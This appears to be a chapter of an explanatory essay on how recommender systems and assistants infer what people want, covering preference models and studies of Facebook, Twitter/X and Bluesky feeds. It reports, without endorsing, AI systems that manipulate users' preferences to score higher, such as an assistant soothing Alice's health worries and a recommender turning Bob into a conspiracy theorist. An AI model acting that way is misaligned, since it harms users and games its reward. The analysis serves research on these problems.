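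Horter argues that robots should not discard mistaken instructions, because a mistaken instruction still carries information about what the person wants. The method that gives each annotator's choice its own β is based on the same idea. Horter also notes that the robot may be the one that is wrong, since it can misunderstand the goal, miss something in the room or overestimate its own abilities.

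These examples are easy because the person would agree at once that they had made a mistake. A client who typed $10,000 instead of $1,000 would be grateful to be asked about it. The impatient client, however, means what they say, and if the account manager asks "Are you sure?" on payday, they will probably say yes. Their instruction conflicts with what they intended a year ago, and nothing in the wording shows which intention should count.

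*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives examples of robots that refuse orders. A nurse robot helps a patient in distress before fetching someone else's water. A robot taxi won't break the law even if nobody is watching. In a more paternalistic example, a robot refuses a request because the person is an alcoholic.

The paper also assumes a chain of command through which the user can override the robot's objection. This matters a great deal in the last example, because without an override the robot would be taking over a decision about the person's life rather than warning them. But an override also weakens the protection, since someone who craves a drink may well use it. It makes more sense for decisions that mainly affect the user than in the nurse robot example, where the mistake would harm another patient.

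### Asking first and undoing later

Suppose the client tells the account manager to pay out the bonus. Leaving the money in the plan would gain the client $400 if they are acting on impulse, but would cost them $900 in fees and trouble if they need the cash for rent. The table shows the average benefit of each policy compared with paying out as instructed.

| Policy | 60% chance of an impulse | 80% chance of an impulse |
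| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay out as instructed | $0 | $0 |
| Save the money, with no refund | −$120 | $140 |
| Save it, with a refund that costs the client $50 | $220 | $310 |
| Ask, and get a considered answer | $240 | $320 |

Overriding the client beats obedience only if the chance of an impulse is above 69 percent. If the manager estimates that chance at 80 percent when it is actually 60 percent, it will override clients and cost them $120 each on average. This risk is the argument for literal obedience, which gives up some possible gains but doesn't depend on a model of the client's errors.

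Asking the client does best in the table, ignoring the inconvenience to them, because the client knows about the rent and the manager doesn't. However, this assumes that the client thinks carefully before answering, and on payday the manager would be asking the same impatient person who gave the instruction. The manager could instead ask a year earlier and let the client choose how firmly to bind themselves, but the client's circumstances might change by payday. It could also ask why the client wants the money, since "my rent is due" is more informative than a second "yes".

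The refund does almost as well, and it protects people when the manager guesses wrong. But the figures assume that everyone who needs the money claims it and nobody acting on impulse does. If only half of those with rent to pay claim the refund, the average benefit at 60 percent falls from $220 to $50. The retirement plan results suggest this is a real danger, because most people stay with the default they are given.

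The impatient client could also claim the refund straight away. At k = 0.5, they prefer $1,000 now to $1,400 later until the wait falls to 0.8 of a year, about ten weeks after payday. Delaying refunds by ten weeks would therefore hold the money until they preferred to wait for the $1,400, but it would also delay the refund for someone with overdue rent. A reversible default works on impulsive people because undoing it takes effort or time, which also burdens people who had a good reason to refuse it.

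The manager could make exceptions for urgent needs, but this would lead to more questions and some false claims. For small sums, it may be better just to pay out. No policy in the table is best for every client, and the comparison depends on both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.

### When the system changes what people want

So far the client's considered preferences have been hard to find, but they haven't depended on the system. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies systems that can change them. In the paper's example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Then she asks for fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well.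 Alice would then be content, but her earlier self would be horrified.

Carroll and colleagues represent a person's preferences with a reward function that can change over time, partly because of what the system does. The system then needs a rule for which version of the person should judge each outcome. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every version of the person that the system could bring about.

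Their simplest example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. The original Bob rates this at −100, but once he has changed he rates each further helping at +100. If the system counts each moment by Bob's feelings at the time, and doing nothing is worth zero, ten rounds of conspiracies score

−100 + 9 × 100 = 800.

It will therefore convert him whenever there are more than two rounds. Carroll and colleagues say that recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time implicitly follow this rule. Planning only one step ahead would remove the incentive in Bob's case, but they show that short horizons can create other incentives to influence people.

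Judging everything by the person's original preferences would protect Bob if he started out uninterested in conspiracies, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracies forever. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie initially approves of. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

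Ratings alone aren't enough to judge whether an influence is bad. Suppose an account manager gradually turns our client into a keen saver, and the client rates the first month −100 but each later month +100. This has the same mathematical structure as Bob's case, yet many people would call it good advice. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make an influence seem desirable. A designer has to consider other factors, such as whether the system deceived the client or whether the client agreed to be coached.

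This also weakens the argument that people disown their errors on reflection. If the system has shaped the client's reflection, their later approval is poor evidence that the correction was right. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets compliance by shaping what they want. Asking the client whether they are happy with the account manager has the same weakness.

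Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for systems that can change people's preferences. Each one either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many situations the best action was to do nothing. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences are changing without a theory of how to do it. But friends usually help one person at a time, and others can see what they are doing. An account manager could influence thousands of clients in the same way, so a wrong view about saving would push them all in the same direction.

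## Why can engagement rise while satisfaction falls?

A recommender can make people worse off without changing what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a platform whose users have fixed preferences and whose owner only wants them to be happy. The platform still serves them poorly because it measures their happiness by the time they spend on it.

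### Two systems and one viewer

The model divides each viewer into two decision makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats System 2's preferences as the viewer's own. Like hyperbolic discounting, the model can represent people who act against their own plans.

The viewer watches a series of items, such as short videos. Watching each one means giving up W, the value of whatever else the viewer could have done with the time. At first, an item is worth v to system 2 on average. After each item, there is a probability q that the next one will still have value to system 2. Otherwise, all further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also has a probability p of triggering system 1, in which case the viewer goes straight on to the next item without stopping to think. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of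 the content.

We can work out the average session in two parts.

1. While system 2 is still interested, each item has a 1 − q chance of being the last one it wants. This part therefore lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item gains the viewer v − W.
2. Once system 2 has had enough, the viewer leaves as soon as an item fails to hook system 1. There is a probability p of watching at least one extra item, p² of watching at least two, and so on. These add up to p/(1 − p) extra items, and each one costs the viewer W.

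Adding the two parts gives

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if the expected utility is negative. The table shows what happens when v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| p | Items system 2 wants | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
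| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | – | – | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.9, sessions become almost three times as long, averaging 14 items, and the viewer loses nine-tenths of the benefit. Sessions would also average 14 items if p stayed at 0 and q rose to 13/14 because the videos held the viewer's considered interest for longer, but utility would then be 28. The platform would measure the same average session length in both cases.

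More detailed records of session length would help only a little. With p = 0 and q = 13/14, about 7 percent of sessions end after one item, compared with 2 percent when p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, so the platform could tell these two cases apart. However, p and q affect session length in the same way. Swapping the values in the second case, to p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged but raises utility from 1 to 16.

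### The content manifold

A platform can't set p, q and v directly. It chooses features it can observe, such as a video's genre or length, and each choice produces some combination of the three numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of achievable combinations the platform's content manifold. The shape of this set determines whether longer sessions mean that users are more satisfied.

If better videos raise both q and v while p stays at zero, session length and utility rise together, and maximising engagement is the right policy. If the platform can change only p, maximising engagement drives the viewer's utility to zero. Every increase in p makes sessions longer as long as the viewer keeps visiting, and the viewer keeps visiting until utility falls to zero. Sessions are therefore longest at that point, which in our example is p = 10/11. A platform that ran one experiment after another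 would see sessions grow steadily to 15 items, then drop to none when the viewer went "cold turkey".

Moreish content may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v = 3 + p, with W and q as before.

| p | v | Session length | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 3.55 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 14 | 5.5 |
| 0.936 | 3.94 | 19.7 | 0 |

Engagement and utility now rise together until p reaches about 0.55, so removing everything moreish would make the viewer worse off. Beyond that point utility falls, but sessions keep getting longer, so the engagement data doesn't show the change. The early rise in utility depends on how much enjoyment increases with moreishness. With these numbers, v has to rise by more than 0.2 as p goes from 0 to 1, or utility falls from the start.

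Engagement can rise while utility falls even when system 1 plays no part. Suppose a platform replaces a short repair tutorial with a long series of clips, so that q rises to 0.9 and v falls to 1.5. The average session doubles from 5 items to 10, and utility halves from 10 to 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content isn't the best content for the viewer, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a higher q and a lower v.

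They also prove that engagement is a safe target when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. For example, suppose p never exceeds 0.05, v is always within 0.1 of 3, and sessions with the best content last five items. Maximising engagement then leaves the viewer at most about 1.2 worse off, out of a possible 10 or so. But a platform can't check these conditions with engagement data alone.

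### Surveys and user counts

Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to learn what kind of content manifold a platform has, rather than treating the answers as the main target. One method is to ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. The table shows the expected average answers in the two cases with 14-item sessions, if people report their utility accurately.

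| Items in this session | p = 0.9, q = 0.8 | p = 0, q = 13/14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 40 |
| 30 | −5.7 | 60 |

If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish.

A platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. If they watched 14 items, 9 more than they wanted, then p/(1 − p) = 9, so p is 0.9. Unwanted viewing is useful to measure but risky to minimise, because people who never visit have none, and in the example where moreish videos are also more enjoyable, utility is highest when people watch about 1.2 more items than they wanted.

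The number of visitors is another clue, because people with better things to do quit first. Suppose W varies evenly from 0.5 to 1 across users, with v = 3 and q = 0.8. At p = 0.9, everyone visits and sessions average 14 items. At p = 0.95, sessions average 24 items, but only the quarter of users with W below 0.625 still visit. A team that measured engagement only among active users would report a rise from 14 to 24 items, even though the average across all users fell from 14 to 6.

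### Breaks and autoplay

In the model, a suggested break is an item with low moreishness and low value that leaves the viewer's interest in other content intact. When a platform mixes several kinds of item at random, the feed's p, q and v are weighted averages of the items' p, q and v. Suppose one item in ten is a break with p = 0, v = 0 and q very close to 1. Adding these breaks to the feed with p = 0.9 cuts average session length from 14 to 9.8 and raises utility from 1 to 5.2. Adding them to the feed with p = 0 lengthens sessions slightly, from 5 to 5.6, and lowers utility from 10 to 9.4. If people often leave as soon as a break appears, this suggests the feed is moreish.

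Autoplay has the opposite effect, because it gives system 2 fewer chances to regain control. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about videos embedded on other sites, which reach people who never decided to open the app. They acknowledge that all these inferences require prior assumptions about how each feature affects p, q and v, because this can't be learned from the data.

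The calculation for breaks also assumes that the rest of the feed stays the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a "sleep reminder" campaign on a short-video platform that led to a lasting increase in late-night use. According to the paper, use rose because people's reactions to the celebrity-recorded reminders gave the recommender new information that helped it match videos to viewers. The study does not establish whether the viewers were worse off.

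### When people choose from a menu

Many services show several options at once. More options give system 2 a better choice, but each one might also hook system 1. If each has a 20 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent with five options and 89 percent with ten. Kleinberg and colleagues find that the number of options that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the viewer. This doesn't always hold, because a viewer who fears getting hooked may become pickier and leave sooner when there are more options.

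*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models which item people choose rather than how long they stay. Each item has an enrichment value, which is what the person really wants from it, and a temptation value. People choose the item with the highest weighted average of the two. The table uses made-up values and gives temptation three times the weight of enrichment.

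| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Cat video | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Online gambling (off the platform) | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Studying for an exam (off the platform) | 10 | 2 | 4 |

If the person would otherwise gamble, they will ignore a recommendation for the documentary and gamble anyway. The best recommendation is the science show. Adding the cat video would do harm, because the person would choose it over the science show. If the person would otherwise study, the platform should recommend the documentary or nothing, so that they go back to work.

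To estimate the two values, Anwar and colleagues combine clicks with ratings, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. The platform also has to ask people how worthwhile their other activities are. In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this method gave users more enrichment than recommending by clicks, by ratings, or by enrichment or temptation alone. It also did best in a test based on film ratings from MovieLens. But MovieLens doesn't record which films people were shown but didn't choose, so the researchers simulated the clicks, fitted their own model to the result and used it to generate people's choices. The test therefore can't show whether real people choose this way.

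### What if the assumptions are wrong?

The basic model assumes that every item comes from the same distribution, however long the viewer has been watching. Kleinberg and colleagues also analyse a version in which the viewer gradually tires of the feed. Suppose each item is worth 80 percent as much as the one before, starting from 3, and W is still 1. The viewer still quits when p passes 10/11, but sessions no longer grow steadily as p rises to that point. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 shortens the average session from 6 items to 5.5, because a viewer who expects to get hooked leaves one item earlier if they get the chance. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) also assumes that interest declines with extended use, since otherwise good recommendations would make engagement grow forever.

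The assumption that viewers have accurate foresight matters more. They need to know how much a typical visit is worth to them, though not the values of p, q and v. Knowing this lets them leave before visits do them harm on average. Suppose p is 0.95 and a viewer thinks it is 0.9. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, they expect a utility of 1 from each visit and get −9. They would keep coming back until they noticed the mistake.

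The model also leaves out habit formation. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who learn partly by planning and partly by habit. When the recommender maximised engagement, users who found most content addictive mainly settled into compulsive use instead of quitting. Adding a second component that discouraged long sessions reduced compulsive use, but many users then left altogether. Balanced use was more stable when both components learned from every interaction. Because the users were simulated, these results show what could happen if people learn this way.

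Treating system 2 as the true self is a value judgement. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reports that the strongest recent support from neuroscience is for a theory of self-control based on a single calculation of reward, effort and missed opportunities, not a contest between two systems. Kleinberg and colleagues say they use the two names only for vividness and that their formulas don't depend on how the brain works. But the formulas assign no value to anything the viewer enjoys after system 2 wants to stop. If each of the nine extra videos at p = 0.9 gave 0.5 of pleasure that the viewer would later endorse, utility would be 5.5 instead of 1.

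The platform in the model aims only to improve its users' welfare. Few real platforms do, and one that profits from viewing time would have less reason to look for the problem. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) instead assumes that the algorithm maximises engagement, and asks whether users can steer it. In its model, system 2 decides whether to accept each recommendation and system 1 decides how long to stay.

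In one of Shirali's examples, someone at work wants calm music but gets drawn into songs by a favourite singer. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to them and the singer 8, and most other listeners want the singer. To teach the algorithm, the listener has to refuse the singer and give up 8 now for the sake of 10 later. This is worthwhile only if they look far enough ahead:

horizon > 10/(10 − 8) = 5 recommendations.

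A less patient listener accepts the singer, and the algorithm keeps recommending more. If the singer were worth 9.5, the listener would need to look 20 recommendations ahead. A button for showing disinterest makes this easier. If the nuisance of pressing it is equivalent to losing 1 unit of value, and the singer keeps people listening twice as long as calm music does, the listener in the first case needs to look only 3.5 recommendations ahead instead of 5. The listener can then show disinterest without refusing the singer every time. These results assume that listeners know what each kind of music is worth to them and that the algorithm has an accurate model of how listeners behave.

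### Learning from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, object that viewers in the original model either stay or quit entirely, so by the time a platform notices a problem, the viewer has gone. In their model, people visit more or less often depending on their past sessions, and the platform infers what they value from when they return. The model makes no assumptions about how long each session lasts.

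Every session temporarily raises the rate of future visits in two ways. An impulsive boost fades quickly, while a boost from real value lasts longer. The rate of visits at any moment is

μ + the sum over past visits of [a₁δ₁e^(−δ₁s) + a₂δ₂e^(−δ₂s)],

where μ is the person's basic visiting rate and s is the time since each past visit. The numbers a₁ and a₂ are the average numbers of extra visits that the session triggers directly through impulse and through value. They depend on how well the session's content matches the person's impulsive and considered tastes. The decay rates δ₁ and δ₂ set how fast the boosts fade. In most of the simulations, δ₁ is 4 and δ₂ is 1. If time is in days, a day later less than 2 percent of the impulsive boost remains, compared with 37 percent of the boost from value.

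Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data on visits will separate the two tastes if the decay rates differ. The proof also requires that the platform already knows the items' features, that sessions cover a wide enough variety of content, and that what people see doesn't depend on when they visited before. Ordinary recommenders may break the last condition because they update their suggestions after each visit.

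In the simulations, the method recovered the person's tastes and chose items with the highest utility available. When impulsive and considered tastes conflicted even slightly, recommending by the sum of the two achieved only about half that utility. But the simulated people followed the same model that the researchers fitted, and the method needed a lot of data. The test of different decay rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions, all from one simulated person. Someone who visited ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a platform could pool data from people who behave alike.

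The method can separate fast-fading effects from slow ones, but it assumes that the slow effects reflect what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a designer must bring this kind of assumption to the data. If a compulsive habit kept someone coming back for months, the model would count the habit as value. Agarwal and colleagues therefore exclude long-term addiction, and cite evidence that people tend to stay with services they find useful. They also warn against simply maximising the number of daily users, because a platform could do that with moreish sessions that keep renewing the impulsive boost.

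Return visits may also be related to session length. In the data behind *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), people typically came back about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. This may be because they enjoyed the longer sessions, because they were hooked, or because heavy users both stay longer and visit more often.

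## What do studies of feeds and chat assistants show?

Studies of real products confirm that people can use something heavily without being much better off, though most of the measured effects are small. In the most direct test, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would want for deactivating their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. About 61 percent would accept less than $102, and the researchers paid a random group of these people to deactivate.

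Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day for participants. Their reported wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people ordinarily differ. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one. Participants who deactivated also knew less about the news. Several weeks after the experiment, they still used Facebook over a fifth less than the control group, and they asked for less money to give it up again. The price people put on a habit may therefore overstate its value to them. But the experiment excluded anyone who wanted more than $102 to deactivate, presumably the people most attached to Facebook. It also only compared using Facebook with not using it. To learn whether a different ranking would serve people better, researchers have to study the feed itself.

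### Quick choices and slow ones on Facebook

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether algorithms pick up more prejudice from behaviour that people give little thought to. They compared Facebook's News Feed algorithm, which ranks posts by a user's friends, with its People You May Know algorithm, which ranks potential new friends. Users reported acting more automatically when scrolling through posts than when looking through suggested friends.

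The researchers asked users how much they wanted to see particular posts. The answers partly matched News Feed's ranking, so the algorithm had learned something about what people want. But according to a research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute, the algorithm ranked posts by friends of another race lower even after the researchers accounted for those answers. White users, for example, were less likely to see their Black friends' posts. In India, the algorithm ranked Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users and Hindu friends' posts lower for Muslim users. The researchers detected no such bias in friend suggestions in either country.

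The audit alone can't show that haste was the cause, because News Feed and friend suggestions differ in many ways besides how carefully people use them. Better evidence comes from a laboratory experiment in which subjects chose among films recommended by strangers, whose names indicated whether they were in the subject's own group. Subjects favoured films recommended by their own group, and did so more when the researchers rushed them. A recommender trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on the unhurried choices, and its bias was easier to detect than the bias in the choices. The robot umpire could exaggerate human errors in the same way.

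### What Twitter users wanted to see

Engagement with a post might reflect a considered interest in it or just a reaction to it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tried to tell these apart by asking Twitter users about the posts in their own feeds. They had 806 Americans install a browser extension in February 2023. The extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

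The table shows how the tweets chosen by the algorithm differed from the latest tweets, in standard deviations (SD). The figures come from the study's preprint. Participants answered the questions about politics only for tweets they had marked as political.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
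| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets. Engagement conflicted with stated preference in politics, where the algorithm chose angrier tweets and people wanted them less. Readers of the algorithm's tweets felt more of all four emotions in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their feeds bring users back.

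Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithmic feed. In a later study from outside the company, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and likewise found that switching to the algorithm increased engagement. People's answers support a much smaller improvement overall than a team would infer from usage alone, and a decline for political tweets.

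Milli and colleagues also tested a different ranking. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets from the pool of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. It was bound to do well on stated preference because the researchers built it from the same answers, so that result can't show that people would enjoy using such a feed.

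The new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore strengthen an echo chamber. In the Facebook audit, which concerned race and religion, deliberate choices had seemed to reduce favouritism towards people's own group. But Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate, in which case slowing people down would not remove it.

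The echo chamber can be avoided. The pool of tweets was tiny, and ranking by engagement had selected about half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. Many tweets also had equal scores, and the researchers had ordered these at random. When they instead broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. A designer who does this adds a goal of their own, since the users had expressed no preference between the tied tweets.

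The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a row is unlike scrolling past them. Over time, the algorithm also affects the chronological feed used for comparison, because people often follow accounts it has shown them.

### Arguing with posts on X

Replies may explain part of the mismatch, because people reply not only to friends and things they like but also to people they think are wrong. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. The users completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and achievement. A language model then labelled each post in their feeds with the values it expressed.

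The researchers ranked the 19 values by their importance to each person, and again by how strongly the algorithm promoted posts expressing them. They compared the two rankings with a correlation, where 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation. They did the same for the accounts people followed and for the posts they reacted to.

| Compared with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
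| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

The accounts people followed and the posts they liked and reposted broadly fitted their values, but their replies showed almost no such pattern. Although replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement, code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a 1 percent chance of a reply could add as much to a post's score as a 27 percent chance of a like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, the algorithm counts the replies as interest, and it shows them more similar posts.

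The evidence for this loop is thin. The analysis of personal engagement used 961 events from 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies. Nobody tested the effect of changing the weight on replies, and Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. The main result is better supported for Democrats than for Republicans, because a replication found a correlation of −0.20 for Democrats but 0.04 for Republicans.

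It's also debatable whether a feed should match people's values. Someone who cares about tradition may use X for football scores. The correlations show that the algorithm promotes values people rank low, but not that people dislike the posts.

### Inferring value from several signals

If replies are a poor sign of value and likes a good one, a platform could learn how much to trust each signal. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) propose a way to do this in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They treat value as a hidden variable that influences everything a person does with a post. To link value to data, the platform's designer chooses an "anchor", a behaviour whose relation to value the designer is willing to assume. On Twitter, the anchor was using the option to see a kind of content less often.

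A simplified version shows why one anchor helps so much. Suppose people press the "see less often" button only on posts they don't value. Suppose also that, among posts they don't value, they are equally likely to press it whatever else they did with the post. Then

P(not valued | behaviour) = P(button | behaviour) / P(button | not valued).

In a made-up example, people press the button on 1 percent of the posts they don't value, 0.1 percent of the posts they like and 0.6 percent of the posts they reply to. Dividing the last two rates by 1 percent, the platform finds that people don't value 10 percent of the posts they like and 60 percent of the posts they reply to. It can do the same for combinations, such as a reply with a like. Even if it doesn't know the 1 percent figure, it can still rank the behaviours, because it divides all their rates by the same number.

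Few people press the button, but the platform needs those presses only to learn what more common behaviours mean. It can then estimate the value of posts on which nobody pressed the button, which is a large advantage over ranking directly by survey answers.

The result depends on the two assumptions about the button. If people who argue online are also quicker to press buttons, the calculation will underestimate the value of posts with replies. Engagement data alone cannot settle this because, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, researchers have to assume how behaviour relates to what people want. Milli, Belli and Hardt applied the method to data from millions of Twitter users and checked qualitatively whether the results made sense, which is weaker evidence than a trial in which people used the resulting feed.

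Platforms already mix signals in simpler ways. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms predict how users would answer survey questions about posts and include the predictions in their rankings. They also agreed that this can make users more likely to return. But engagement still dominates these rankings, partly because people answer few surveys.

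### Letting people set their own feeds

A platform could instead ask people what they want from the whole feed. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave X users a slider for each of the 19 values, from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). A language model scored how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. The program multiplied each score by the slider's setting, added up the results and put the posts with the highest totals first. If someone sets caring to 1, reputation to −0.5 and the rest to 0, a post that scores 4 for caring and 6 for reputation gets 4 − 3 = 1 point. A post that scores 2 for caring and 0 for reputation gets 2 points and ranks higher.

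The researchers tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their own value settings. Each person saw two unlabelled feeds, one ranked by those settings and one ranked by X, and had to pick the one that used their settings. Random guessing would be right half the time.

In the first experiment, 141 people compared feeds ranked by a single value that they had rated as important, and chose correctly 76 percent of the time. In the second, 250 people set sliders themselves. They chose correctly 73 percent of the time if they had changed one slider, but 62 percent if they had changed more. People apparently find it hard to recognise a feed that balances many values, even when they set the sliders themselves.

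The sliders put posts in an order that had almost nothing in common with X's, but the tests didn't measure whether people liked the new feed more. In Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, Epstein, who worked on both studies of values, warns that ranking by stated values might do little more than echo personal tastes.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), a small study of people aged 18 to 24, found less sign of an echo chamber. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react to them. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from reliable sources but didn't react to such posts more.

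Twenty participants later acted as feed designers. Each chose an imaginary young person, such as a liberal activist or a conservative, and arranged posts for them from a set of 15. Their feeds put trustworthy sources first and were about as politically mixed as a feed ranked by popularity. Participants also considered their own feeds more satisfying than the one ranked by popularity.

These results probably make people's considered tastes look better than they are. Participants were designing for somebody else, in a video interview with a researcher, and the 15 posts were already politically balanced. Kim and colleagues also interviewed only people whose clicks conflicted with how they allocated their coins, and the test for a conflict was easy to meet. A person qualified by reacting to a low-quality post and then giving that category one coin or none, when an even split would have given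 each post only 1.25 coins. Milli and colleagues asked people what they themselves wanted to see, which may be why their participants chose a narrower political range.

People may also struggle to say what they want. Someone who asks for "sports news" may forget to mention that they dislike football. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had 400 people write a description of a feed they would like. A language model then interviewed half of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities they wanted in a post. The other half used a list of things to consider to write a second description. The researchers built a feed from each of a person's two descriptions, using up to 20,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, and asked which feed the person preferred.

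| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written with guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview helped in this study, but it had made almost no difference in an earlier version with 102 people, where 40 percent preferred the interview feed and 38 percent the original. The researchers then changed the interviewer's instructions and started asking how much each wish mattered. Even in the larger study, some people found the interview feeds repetitive or irrelevant, because their detailed requests ruled out most of the available posts. The study compared two feeds that people had described themselves, so it can't show that either is better than a platform's usual feed. Participants may also have been able to tell which feed they had worked harder on.

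### A quieter feed on Bluesky

A field experiment on Bluesky provides the most realistic test of a replacement. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The first feed showed posts that people were likely to engage with, and the second showed the newest posts. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to people who post constantly, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

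The engagement feed contained about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more afterwards. The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic posts and outrage. After the election, its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

This is encouraging for platforms that fear a calmer feed would bore people. However, the engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so giving it up made little difference by those measures. X might lose more, because its algorithm does raise engagement. The university's account doesn't compare time spent on the three feeds, and Bluesky's users lean left.

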